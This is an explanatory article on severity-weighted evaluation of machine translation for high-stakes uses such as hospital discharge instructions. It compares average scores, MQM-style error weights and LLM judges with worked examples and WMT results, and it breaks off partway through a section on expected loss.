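# Severity-weighted evaluation of machine translation in high-stakes communication

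## What a translation error is and why its stakes matter

Machine translation is the use of a computer program to turn text in one language into text in another. Most of its use is casual. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 99.97% of machine translation users are not translation professionals. An odd phrase does little damage when someone is reading a menu or a social media post. Errors can do more harm in hospitals, courts and emergency services, where a reader may act on the translation at once and have no way to check it.

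Researchers usually compare translation systems by average quality over many passages. Severity-weighted evaluation gives serious errors more weight than trivial ones, so one missing warning can outweigh a lot of clumsy phrasing. People still disagree about how much more weight serious errors should get and who decides what is serious. Most of the evidence comes from medicine.

### How programs translate, and how they lose content

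Strictly speaking, translation concerns written text and interpreting concerns speech. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* that hospitals employ separate staff for the two jobs, with medical translators handling documents and interpreters handling conversations in real time. When a mistake occurs in conversation, the patient can look puzzled or ask again, but a mistake in a written sheet goes home with the patient.

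Two kinds of program now do most machine translation. A dedicated neural translation model learns from large collections of texts paired with their translations. It writes its output piece by piece, choosing each piece as a likely continuation given the original and what it has already written. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns to continue all kinds of text and translates when prompted. According to *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), this ability emerges even without explicit training on paired texts, and large language models have overtaken dedicated translation models.

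Neither procedure checks that the translation covers every sentence of the original. If the program skips one, the text can still read smoothly. *M²PO* (2025), a paper on training language models to translate more faithfully, distinguishes omissions, which leave out content of the original, from hallucinations, which add content that the original never had. Fluent language often hides both. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial on discharge instructions at Seattle Children's Hospital, which chose a dedicated neural model over a large language model partly because it feared hallucinations.

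### Fluency, adequacy and the units of scoring

Since the early 1990s, evaluators have distinguished between a translation's fluency and its adequacy. Fluency is how natural and grammatical the translation is, regardless of what the original said. Adequacy is how fully and correctly it conveys the original's meaning. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) point out in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that judging the two requires different evidence. Anyone who knows the target language can judge fluency from the translation alone. Adequacy depends on both texts, so a judge who sees only the translation may be unable to tell that a sentence is missing or that a name has changed.

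In many evaluations, a program or a person compares the machine's output with a third text, a human translation called the reference. A reference is useful evidence, but it records one translator's choices. Gain and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." The proposal could be Ravi's or Mohan's. If the human translator chose Mohan and the machine kept the ambiguity, the machine's version differs from the reference but is still faithful to the original.

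The unit that receives a score is the segment, usually a sentence or a short passage. Its length varies between studies. Martos and colleagues cut 34 sets of discharge instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words, while Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, scored whole paragraphs. A missing sentence is easier to overlook in a longer segment. It leaves an obvious blank when every sentence is its own segment, but in an 80-word section it is surrounded by good text.

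### Severity and critical errors

Severity is how serious an error is, on a stated scale. The type of error does not settle it, and omissions show this well. In the scoring guide of Martos and colleagues, where 1 is the worst score and 5 the best, one translation kept the sentence "I do not feel good" and lost the instruction after it, to take rescue and controller medicines. That earned a 1, for harm to the patient. Another translation lost the words "on-call" from an instruction to phone the orthopedic resident but kept the number to dial, and earned a 5, for no effect on care. (Other scales run the opposite way. For Popov and colleagues a 5 is the gravest error, so the bare number means little without its scale.)

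Popov and colleagues put omission in its own category because it gives readers "no chance to identify the lack of information", whereas they can see when a phrase has been left in the original language. Their annotators were instructed not to mark every omission as an error, however, since a good translator sometimes leaves out a word that the target language does not need.

Critical errors are at the top of the scale, and researchers define them in two ways. Al Sharou and Specia (2022), in *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, define them by their consequences, as errors that change the meaning so much that the translation can mislead, with possible implications for health, safety, law, money, religion or reputation. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), a re-examination of a widely used set of test translations, adopts a definition based on usability, "issues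 that render the content unfit for use". The definitions mostly cover the same cases, but not always. Gibberish is unfit for use but may hurt nobody, because the reader can see that it is gibberish, while a fluent instruction that has lost the word "not" can mislead because it looks usable. Taken broadly, a critical error is one that meets either definition.

Mistranslation, hallucination and deletion can each produce a critical error. The best-known case in Al Sharou and Specia is a mistranslation from outside medicine. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian worker after a program translated his Arabic social media post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them".

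Errors are also more likely in some languages than in others. A low-resource language has little digital text for training or testing systems. In *Omnilingual MT*, a Meta report on a system for 1,600 languages, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) count a language as low-resource if it has fewer than one million paired documents, most of them single sentences. They call such definitions "somewhat arbitrary", although translation quality in their experiments shifted clearly around that point. They also found these languages hard to evaluate because many systems produce output that looks fluent but is unintelligible, or is not in the requested language.

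### Two translations of one discharge sheet

Suppose a hospital sends a patient home with a sheet of ten English sentences. They cover the dose of a new medicine, wound care, the signs that mean the patient should return and the date of the next appointment. One of them is "Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine." The patient reads no English, so the hospital runs the sheet through a translation system.

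System A drops the ibuprofen sentence and translates the other nine perfectly. System B keeps all the content, but eight of its ten sentences are awkward. Which system is better?

Someone who saw only the two translations would surely pick A, because its nine sentences read as if a native speaker had written them and there is no sign that a tenth is missing. A reader who also has the English sheet can see the omission, but how much it should change the choice depends on facts outside the texts. If the medicine is a blood thinner, adding ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding, and patients can buy ibuprofen without a prescription, so there may be no doctor or pharmacist to warn them. If the patient never takes painkillers, the omission does no harm. Awkward wording can also do harm, because a tired patient may stop reading B's sheet halfway down and miss the warning.

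The two systems are exaggerated, but real translations also contain far more clumsy phrasing than omissions. Popov and colleagues had 13 professional translators examine English-to-Russian translations by seven leading systems and one human from a 2024 evaluation campaign. The translators marked 1.96 fluency errors per segment and only 0.17 omissions. The omissions were more severe, averaging 3.58 against 2.80 for fluency errors on a scale where 5 is worst. An evaluation that counts errors without grading their severity will therefore mostly measure fluency.

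Patients may not be able to spot a translation error themselves. Xiao and colleagues tested a similar situation with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. Each visitor saw short Spanish messages with English translations, some of them faulty, and chose which of two pictures matched the Spanish. In one message, the Spanish for "I stepped on letters and signs" was translated as "Write letters and signs", which suggested a picture of a wall of sticky notes when the correct picture showed a decorated floor. Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error. Those who knew some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed changes of meaning. The 63 who knew none noticed neither, even though English speakers in an earlier check had been able to pick out the clumsy sentences. When a translation was misleading, visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more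 often. Only a fictional lost item was at stake, and the researchers had deliberately prompted or engineered the errors. A patient has more reason to read closely than a museum visitor does, but is no better able to tell that a sentence has been left out.

Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, makes a related point about voice assistants with another invented case, a follow-up call in Somali after an operation. In this example, one missed warning sign could block the use of a system even if its average performance was good. Hussein calls this rule a non-compensatory safety gate, meaning that good performance elsewhere cannot make up for failing it. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested it on patients.

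### Who relies on machine translation, and why

About 25 million people in the United States speak English less than "very well", according to the census estimate that Martos and colleagues use. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received their discharge instructions in that language.

Professional translators are in short supply, and their work takes time. Martos and colleagues report that a professional translation can arrive within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances but more commonly takes several days. By then, an emergency patient has gone home. In *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) describe translation teams too small for the demand, with heavy workloads and long queues. *The development of a technologic approach to improve access* reports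 that the cost and labour of certified translators can be insurmountable for a whole hospital system.

*Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* notes that clinicians often use Google Translate informally, usually without their institution's approval and with no record that anyone could audit later. In *Understanding language barriers within patient portals*, a study of 20 Spanish-speaking caregivers, the workarounds for reading online medical records included machine translation and asking children or other relatives. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, a London study, likewise describes unsupervised machine translation of medical information as common. The realistic alternative to System A or System B is therefore often an untrained relative or the untranslated English sheet.

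Institutions are now considering machine translation more formally, partly to save money. St James's Hospital in Dublin hired interpreters 9,382 times in a year and is looking for a technological solution (Carlow Nationalist, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*, 2026). Ireland's Courts Service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting and is considering AI translators (Murphy, *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*, 2026). Anyone making such a decision needs a way to judge whether a system is good enough.

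### Four positions on evaluation

There are four main views of how to do that.

- Score average quality: rate the output over a broad sample of text, take the mean, and prefer the system with the better one.
- Weight errors by severity: have annotators mark each error and grade it, and let the grave ones cost a system more points.
- Judge errors by their consequences: ask what each error would probably do to the person relying on the translation, as studies of hospital interpreters do.
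- Catch critical errors before anyone acts on them: put the effort into finding the dangerous error in the document at hand, whether by software or by a human reviewer, whom US rules already require for some medical texts.

An evaluator can hold more than one of these views, and severity-weighted scores are usually averaged in the end. But the views lead to different advice about the discharge sheet, and the disagreement depends largely on questions of fact, including whether automatic evaluators notice omissions and whether judges agree on severity. If automatic evaluators miss omissions, heavier weights don't help, because there is no recorded error to weight. If one translator calls the lost ibuprofen warning critical and another calls it minor, the final score depends on which translator judged it.

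People also disagree about what to compare machine translation with. A's nine perfect sentences look poor beside a complete professional translation but good beside a sheet the patient cannot read. They also disagree about how widely the evidence applies, since a result for Spanish, which has abundant text, may not hold for Somali. An ordinary trial can also miss rare errors. If a system omits a vital warning once in a thousand sheets, a hospital that tests it on a hundred will probably not see the error.

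## The case for scoring average quality

A hundred discharge sheets are plenty for measuring ordinary translation quality, though they may be too few to reveal a rare omission. At ten sentences a sheet, they yield a thousand scores. The main attraction of judging systems by their average score is that every sentence provides evidence about the system, even when nothing went badly wrong. This method is also cheap and easy to repeat. Its defenders add that averages rank systems correctly, and that a system with a better average usually makes fewer serious errors too.

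Researchers test these claims mainly at WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. Competing systems translate the same texts, and human raters score the results. A companion contest compares the human scores with those of automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations.

### Where the scores come from

Human ratings are the standard that automatic metrics try to predict. For most language pairs in 2025, WMT collected them by Error Span Annotation (ESA). An annotator compares the translation with the original, marks each error as minor or major, and then moves a slider between 0 and 100. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, give the guidance that annotators received: 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect. The marked errors do not determine the number. Marking them makes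 the annotator look closely before choosing one. A system's score is then the mean over its n segments:

system score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Human ratings are slow to collect, and for years the only substitutes were crude. BLEU, which dates from 2002, measures how many of the machine's word sequences also occur in the reference. It finds the share of matching sequences of one, two, three and four words (p₁ to p₄) and combines them:

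BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, a system could score well by producing only the few words it is most likely to get right. If the output has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is larger than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

Take the ibuprofen warning, with English standing in for the patient's language. The reference is "Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine" and the machine writes "Do take ibuprofen with this medicine". All six of its words match, and so do four of its five two-word sequences, three of its four three-word sequences and two of its three four-word sequences. After a brevity penalty of 0.85 the score is 0.67, or 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The perfectly safe "Avoid ibuprofen while on this medicine" has no matching three-word sequence and scores 0. (In fairness to BLEU, its intended use is on whole test sets,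 not single sentences. It pools the counts over many segments, where unlucky wording affects every system and largely cancels out.)

chrF, from 2015, does something similar with characters, in sequences of up to six, so a word with the wrong ending still earns partial credit. It uses two shares. P is the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output:

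chrF = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)

The formula gives R more influence than P, so missing content costs more than surplus content.

Both metrics now serve mainly as baselines for newer ones, which compare meaning as well as spelling. BERTScore and YiSi-1 use a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then match words whose numbers are close. COMET instead uses a neural network trained to predict human ratings from the original, the translation and the reference. The common baseline version, COMET-22, was trained largely on ratings collected at WMT between 2017 and 2019. MetricX-25 starts from a much bigger language model with 12 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on ratings from 2015 to 2023, first on standardized direct ratings and then on a mixture of raw ratings and scores calculated from marked errors.

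A hospital translating a new discharge sheet has no reference translation to compare the output with. Quality estimation scores the output using only the original text. CometKiwi, for example, works much like COMET but without the reference.

An LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score a translation, can also work without a reference translation, and it needs no special training. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes a deliberately minimal one. Its prompt contains up to 20 segments and asks for a score for each, without a list of errors or a justification.

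### Cheap, repeatable and precise

Garland and Berger's judge scored the official WMT26 test data, which covered 21 language pairs, using 68.2 million tokens (fragments of words) of input and 10.7 million of output. Software can process that much text quickly, but the organizers of WMT26 (2026), who released the translations in July, expected the human ratings to take until about September.

The programs do best on repeatability. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent on its translation models, compares ten human annotators with ten runs of Tencent's own LLM judge on 651 translations between Chinese and English. On a 0 to 100 scale, scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.57 points across the ten humans and 3.31 points across the ten runs of the judge.

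That does not make the judge right. Tencent also compared each rater's preferences between two translations with a gold standard, which experts had built by revising the annotators' scores. The judge agreed with the gold standard 59.9% of the time and the humans averaged 54.7%, both closer to the 50% expected from a coin toss than to 100%.

Individual scores are noisy, but averaging many of them reduces the noise because scores that are too harsh on some segments offset scores that are too lenient on others. If the errors are independent, the noise in the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of segments. A standard deviation of 15.57 for one human score becomes 15.57 / √400, or 0.78, for the mean of 400 scores. Raters who are unreliable on any given sentence can therefore still be reliable on a system. But averaging removes only the errors that raters do not share. If a judge regularly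 misses omissions, a larger sample will not correct the resulting bias.

With a large enough test set, an evaluator can also establish a difference between two systems that human raters would not confirm. Lavie and colleagues found that a gap of 0.87 BLEU points had an 80% chance of being statistically significant by BLEU's own scores, but the gap had to be 3.0 points for an 80% chance that human ratings would also show a significant difference. With the language model GPT-4.1 as judge, the two thresholds were 1.5 and 6.1 points on a 100-point scale.

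### Whether the averages rank systems correctly

Researchers test a metric at two levels. The system-level test asks whether its averages put whole systems in the same order as human averages do. WMT's current measure, soft pairwise accuracy, also takes confidence into account. For each pair of systems, a significance test on the human scores gives a value p, which is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if the second is, and near 0.5 if the scores cannot separate them. The same test on the metric's scores gives a second p. The metric's credit for that pair is

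1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

and its final result is the mean over all pairs. A metric that cannot separate two systems when the humans clearly can (0.5 against 0.01, say) gets 0.51 for that pair.

The segment-level test is more demanding because it doesn't average a system's scores across segments. It compares translations of the same original segment in pairs and checks whether the metric agrees with the human about which one is better, or that the two are tied. This is the test that matters to a person with a single discharge sheet.

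In 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared 48 evaluators, including BLEU and a dozen general-purpose language models, on 16 language pairs with around 20 translation systems each. On the 14 pairs that had references, the LLM judges did very well at system level, where GPT-4.1 had the highest result (0.849). They did badly at segment level, where YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the top three places, ahead of metrics and models many times their size.

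The table shows those results alongside some from 2026, which *Hy-MT3* reprints from the findings of that year's contest. All figures are averages over language pairs, and a perfect score is 1. The segment-level columns use different measures, so they cannot be compared across years.

| Evaluator | 2025, system | 2025, segment | 2026, system | 2026, segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (LLM judge) | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
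| Claude 4 (LLM judge) | 0.833 | 0.352 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (LLM judge) | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (LLM judge) | – | – | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 | – | – |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| Control that reads only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 | – | – |

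The organizers included the program in the last row, which receives neither the original nor the reference and so can measure little beyond fluency. At segment level in 2025 it scored 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1, but at system level it fell far behind, with 0.572. Evidently, a metric could agree with human raters about single segments that year with little information about adequacy.

Lavie and colleagues were surprised by the strength of the old metrics and could not fully explain it. They had used unusually difficult texts, long segments, and a wider range of languages than before. One partial explanation is that developers now tune translation systems to score well on particular metrics, which then overrate those systems. When the organizers left out the systems likely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level result rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely changed. *Preliminary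 Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) similarly cautions that its ranking, which came from automatic metrics, might favor systems that use such metrics to choose among several candidate translations. Its organizers planned to replace that ranking with one by human raters.

Reference quality matters too. In 2025, the human reference for English to Russian ranked between 9th and 11th out of 19 when raters scored it alongside machine translations. The system-level result for chrF was 0.15 lower on language pairs with poor references than on those with good ones, as one would expect of a metric that scores similarity to the reference.

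The 2026 results are better for LLM judges. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a conference program on a volunteer-edited site, lists the findings paper by Lavie, Hanneman, Perrella and colleagues with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". In the results that *Hy-MT3* reprints, which cover eight language pairs, the leading LLM judges came first at both levels without using references. The segment-level measure was new, and DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) had proposed it in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*. It correlates the differences between a metric's scores for pairs of translations of the same segment with the differences between the human scores. On this measure, Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.736, against 0.610 for COMET-22 and 0.601 for chrF.

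It is hard to say how much of the turnaround comes from better models, because WMT26 also had a new measure, a different set of languages, references that were edited machine output or synthetic text, and a rating procedure that showed annotators three translations at once. Within the 2026 contest, though, the comparison is fair and the lead at segment level is large. Not all LLM judges share that lead, since an entry built on Llama 3.3, an older open model, did worse at both levels than chrF, which counts matching characters. At system level, where whole systems are ranked, chrF still reached 0.890, not far behind 0.924.

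There is good evidence that averages rank systems well, at least when nobody has tuned the systems to the metric. Some clinical trials of translated instructions rely on the same logic when they compare mean ratings. Ranking systems across several languages by one overall mean is riskier, since *XQ-MEval* (2026) found that metrics score translations of equal quality differently in different languages.

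### Good rankings despite poor error detection

A metric can rank systems well and still be poor at finding their errors. In another part of the 2025 contest, programs had to mark the exact characters where a translation went wrong and label each error as major or minor. Lavie and colleagues scored the programs by F1, which combines the share of marked text that was wrong with the share of wrong text that the program marked. An error with the wrong severity label earned half credit. The best program averaged 13.5%. Even a second human annotator, scored against the first in the same way, averaged only 47.5%.

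A defender of averages can fairly reply that evaluators can rank translation systems without locating their errors. If a judge marks the wrong phrase but deducts roughly the right number of points, the average is still about right.

The reply works less well for the worst output. Lavie and colleagues also looked at translations that human raters had scored below 10 out of 100, and asked how well each evaluator could pick them out if it used the best possible cut-off. For English to Serbian, the second human annotator reached an F1 of 86% and the best program 74%. For Egyptian Arabic the figures were 98% and 84%. Many of these translations were in the wrong language, dialect or script, which a reader notices at once. The systems responsible had passed an automatic quality filter on their way to the human raters. (Human raters were no great help in every language. For English to Russian, the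 second annotator managed only 13%.)

### Whether serious errors fall as averages rise

Perhaps the most important argument for average scores is that they track serious errors indirectly. A system that translates better should omit and misread fewer sentences, as well as write more smoothly. If so, a hospital that picks the system with the best average also gets the safest one, without the expense of grading errors by severity.

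*Hy-MT3* reports figures that fit this. Tencent's largest second-generation model averaged 76.75 out of 100 on general translation benchmarks, and its successor averaged 88.50. On a separate collection of 5,000 real-world samples, 21.2% of the older model's translations left out or added something. The newer model's share was 74% lower, at between 5% and 6%. The share with mistranslations fell by 43%.

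The improvement is large and of the kind the argument predicts, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The same type of LLM judge produced both the averages and the error counts, and it takes points off for omissions, so finding fewer omissions raises its averages almost by definition. Any omissions it overlooks are missing from both figures. The comparison also covers only two generations from one developer, which had set out to reduce these errors. Finally, the evidence applies to large differences in quality. A system that scores 88.50 is probably safer than one that scores 76.75, but a hospital is more likely to be choosing between two good systems a couple of points apart, and the one with the higher average could easily be the less safe of the two.

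### The discharge sheet, averaged

In the discharge sheet example, System A omitted the ibuprofen warning, while System B was complete but clumsy. Suppose a rater gives A's nine perfect sentences 100 each and the missing one 0, and gives B's eight awkward sentences 85 each and its other two 100 each.

A = (9 × 100 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 90

B = (8 × 85 + 2 × 100) / 10 = 88

A wins by two points. The omission lowers its score by ten points, and a second missing sentence would bring it down to 80, behind B. B also loses points for its clumsy sentences. The calculation combines two quite different kinds of failure into one figure, and the hospital can produce the same figure for every system on offer.

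The ranking is fragile, however. If the rater had given B's awkward sentences 88 instead of 85, B would have averaged 90.4 and won. B wins whenever those sentences score above 87.5, so whether the chosen sheet includes the warning depends on how much a rater minds clumsy prose. The two-point gap is also well below the 6.1 points by which GPT-4.1's averages had to differ before human raters were likely to confirm a difference between systems.

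A defender of averages would say that the hospital should look at a hundred sheets rather than one. Suppose A's omission was a fluke and its other 99 sheets are perfect. A then averages 99.9 over a thousand sentences, while B, if it goes on as before, stays at 88. Most people would choose A, and they may well be right, since B's patients get awkward instructions every time. But ten slightly clumsy sentences scored at 90 each, with the other 990 perfect, also average 99.9, so the hospital can't tell from the average whether a patient went home without a warning.

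The omission lowers the average even less in a longer document. One missing sentence takes ten points off the score of a ten-sentence sheet but only two off a fifty-sentence sheet, although the danger to the patient is the same. The missing sentence also gets its own zero only if each sentence is scored as a separate segment. In the multi-sentence segments of WMT26, the rater would have to decide how much to mark down an otherwise excellent passage.

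A translation loses 100 points for a missing sentence and 15 for an awkward one, so the average treats one missing sentence as equal to about 6.7 awkward ones. B scores lower only because it has eight awkward sentences. The ratio would be the same if the missing sentence had been the hospital's good wishes for a quick recovery. Anyone who uses a plain average is already giving serious errors a weight, usually without having thought about what it should be.

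## The case for weighting errors by severity

Evaluators who weight errors by severity sort them into a few grades, decide in advance how many points to deduct for each grade, and compare systems by the points they lose. A hospital can then deduct many points for an omitted warning and few for clumsy wording. Whether the safer system scores better depends on the weights and on how evaluators add up the points.

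### How MQM turns errors into a score

The best-known method is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that came out of an EU-funded project in 2014. Its users pick the error types and weights that suit their texts. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version.

An annotator compares the translation with the original and marks the words where something has gone wrong. For each error, the annotator picks a type from seven broad families, such as accuracy or style, which have narrower types beneath them (omission belongs to accuracy). The annotator also grades the error's severity. Lommel and colleagues define four levels, each with a default weight:

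- Neutral (0): a matter of preference, or an error that is not the translator's fault.
- Minor (1): a limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is.
- Major (5): a serious effect on any of these, for example because the meaning has changed significantly.
- Critical (25): the whole text is unfit for its purpose, or there is a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

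The penalty is a sum over all types and severity levels:

penalty = sum of (number of errors × severity weight × type weight)

The type weight is 1 unless the user decides otherwise. A law firm might raise it for accuracy, and an advertiser might raise it for style. The last step is to adjust for length:

score = 100 × (1 − penalty / number of words)

A 1,000-word text with ten minor errors scores 99, as does one with two major errors. A text of the same length with a single critical error scores 97.5.

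Scores like these crowd together just under 100. In one of Lommel and colleagues' examples, a buyer of legal translations tolerates 5 penalty points per thousand words (a score of 99.5), while a buyer of technical help texts tolerates 28 (97.2). Users can stretch the scale so that either limit appears as the same round pass mark:

stretched score = 100 − (points per 1,000 words) × (100 − pass mark) / (tolerated points)

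With a pass mark of 90, each penalty point per thousand words lowers the legal translation's score by 2 points on the new scale. For texts that share a limit, stretching the scores makes them easier to read without changing their order.

### Where the weights come from

When weighting errors, machine translation researchers mostly follow *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), in which professional translators annotated entries from WMT's 2020 contest. Freitag and colleagues left out the critical severity level because its definition often depends on context, and they expected annotators of general texts to disagree about it. They fixed the weight of a minor error at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error, and resampled their data to see how stable the system ranking was under each. A weight of 5 best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell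 systems apart.

They made two exceptions. A minor punctuation error carries a penalty of only 0.1, although a comma that changes the meaning, as in "Let's eat, grandma", can still count as major. A segment too garbled to annotate carries a penalty of 25, equal to five major errors. This is the maximum for any segment, because annotators listed at most five errors in each.

The weight of 5 was chosen to give stable rankings, and the weight of 25 was a penalty for gibberish. Neither was an estimate of harm. But 25 has since become the usual penalty for a critical error, however the evaluator defines "critical". *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators* (2025) gives it as the general penalty for critical errors "such as non-translation". *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), which covers translation from classical languages, has an LLM judge deduct 25, 5 or 1 point and calls these "the standard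 weights". *LQM* (2026) applies the same three weights to errors marked by people.

How a scheme defines a critical error can matter more than the weight it assigns to one. *GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) provides a widely used prompt for LLM judges that defines critical errors as those that "inhibit comprehension of the text". A discharge sheet is still comprehensible if its translation omits the ibuprofen warning, so a judge that applied this definition literally would have no reason to call the omission critical, and the weight for critical errors would not apply, however large it was. The omission clearly could be critical under Lommel and colleagues' definition, which includes physical harm.

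Other guidelines set the severity weights further apart. The Japan Translation Federation's guideline uses 1, 10 and 100. The MQM standard recommended 10 for a major error when Freitag and colleagues chose 5.

### Scores without a steep scale

In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the method behind most of WMT's recent human ratings, annotators mark errors but set the score by hand instead of summing the errors. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) presents the method as a cheaper alternative to MQM, with no error types and only two severity levels. A missing sentence leaves no words to mark, so annotators mark a special tag after the translation.

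Kocmi and colleagues distrusted the sum of error weights because it can grow with the length of a segment even when the translation is no worse. In the version that Freitag and colleagues use, which does not adjust for length, a segment with two major errors loses 10 points. If the same text and translation appear twice in a row, the segment loses 20. An annotator who sets the score with a slider can allow for length, but a hospital cannot inspect or change the weights the annotator applies mentally.

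Popov and colleagues, whose data on Russian translations appeared earlier, consider two severity levels too coarse for modern systems because their errors often fall between the two. In their protocol, RATE (Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation), annotators grade each error from 1 to 5, then rate accuracy and fluency separately out of 100. The RATE score is the sum of the error grades. To get an MQM-style score from the same annotations, they count grades 4 and 5 as major errors and 2 and 3 as minor, and ignore 1.

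*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes an LLM judge that uses a similar sum. The judge grades each error from 1 to 4, so one substantial distortion of meaning counts as much as four slight changes of wording.

More grades allow finer distinctions, but adding them up without steeper weights lets common errors dominate the score. Under RATE, the most serious error counts only five times as much as the slightest. In the Russian data, fluency errors accounted for about 5.5 penalty points in the average segment and omissions for only 0.6.

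The choice of formula also affects which translation ranks first. Among Popov and colleagues' eight Russian translations, the human one came first on the average of the accuracy and fluency ratings, second on the RATE sum and third on the MQM-style score. All three rankings came from the same annotators' work on the same segments. The differences at the top were small, and the top three on the RATE sum were not statistically distinguishable, but a buyer who looked only at first place would have chosen differently depending on the formula.

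### The discharge sheet, weighted

On the ten-sentence discharge sheet, System A lost the ibuprofen warning and System B wrote eight awkward sentences. The table shows each system's penalty before any adjustment for length. Each awkward sentence counts as one minor error, or as a grade of 2 under RATE, whose guidelines grade awkward phrasing at 2 or 3.

| Rule | Lost warning | Each awkward sentence | A loses | B loses | Winner |
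|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major error, Freitag and colleagues | 5 | 1 | 5 | 8 | A |
| Major error, earlier MQM standard | 10 | 1 | 10 | 8 | B |
| Critical error, Lommel and colleagues | 25 | 1 | 25 | 8 | B |
| Critical error, Japan Translation Federation | 100 | 1 | 100 | 8 | B |
| Worst grade, Popov and colleagues | 5 | 2 | 5 | 16 | A |
| Worst grade, Kim, Park and Kim | 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 | A |

The ranking of the two systems reverses once the omission is weighted more heavily than eight minor errors. Adjusting for length does not change the ranking, because both systems translated the same sheet. By using a weight of 5, the hospital has in effect decided that six awkward sentences are worse than one lost warning, whereas with a weight of 25 it would take 26. Nothing in the two translations determines which weight is right, so choosing one is a value judgement.

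The flip point of 8 is also within the range of 1 to 10 that Freitag and colleagues tried. They had good reasons to choose 5 for ranking systems on general text, but those reasons are unrelated to patients.

Smaller scoring rules also affect the result. If the whole sheet were a single segment, the limit of five errors per segment would cut B's loss to 5 points and produce a tie. If B's eight flaws were minor punctuation errors, B would lose only 0.8 points under Freitag and colleagues' weights and win easily.

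### What weighting changes in real rankings

Freitag and colleagues' study is the best-known evidence that marking and weighting errors gives better results than asking for an overall score. Its English-to-German set contained ten translations, three of them by humans. WMT's original raters, a mix of researchers and translators, had scored segments from 0 to 100, and their scores ranked the human translations first, fourth and tenth. When errors were marked and weighted using MQM, the human translations took the top three places.

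The weights explain only part of this result, and much of it evidently came from the raters' expertise. Freitag and colleagues also had a separate group of professional translators rate the segments from 0 to 6 without marking errors, and that group put the same three translations on top. However, MQM showed a wider gap between the human and machine translations, and it separated some systems that the 0 to 6 scale scored almost equally.

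Weighting also kept minor errors from dominating the score. Punctuation accounted for 20% of the errors that annotators marked in the German translations, but less than 2% of the machine systems' penalty points. Mistranslations accounted for a third of the errors and more than half of the points.

Omissions gained almost nothing. They made up 3.6% of the errors in German and 3.8% of the machines' penalty points, because annotators graded only 13% of them as major. In the Chinese-to-English set, annotators graded 61% of omissions as major, yet the omissions' share of the points (9.5%) was still close to their share of the errors (8.6%), since other errors there were often major too. A heavy weight does nothing for an omission that the annotator has called minor. (Annotators often disagree about severity, which a later section takes up.)

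In most of the comparisons, the exact weight hardly mattered. Freitag and colleagues found that major errors alone gave almost the same ranking as the full score, because the systems with more major errors mostly had more minor ones as well. The weight decides the result when one system loses more points to major errors and the other loses more to minor ones. Two of the German entries differed slightly in this way. With major errors weighted at 5, Tencent's system lost fewer points per segment to major errors than the European Commission's eTranslation (1.15 against 1.18) but more to minor ones (1.22 against 1.16). eTranslation finished just ahead, with 2.33 points lost against 2.35, though the gap is too small to mean much by itself. With a weight of about 10, the two would have been level.

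### Expected loss and a cap on critical errors

Over many sheets, a weighted score becomes an expected loss, the number of points that a system loses on an average sheet:

expected loss = r(minor) × w(minor) + r(major) × w(major) + r(critical) × w(critical)

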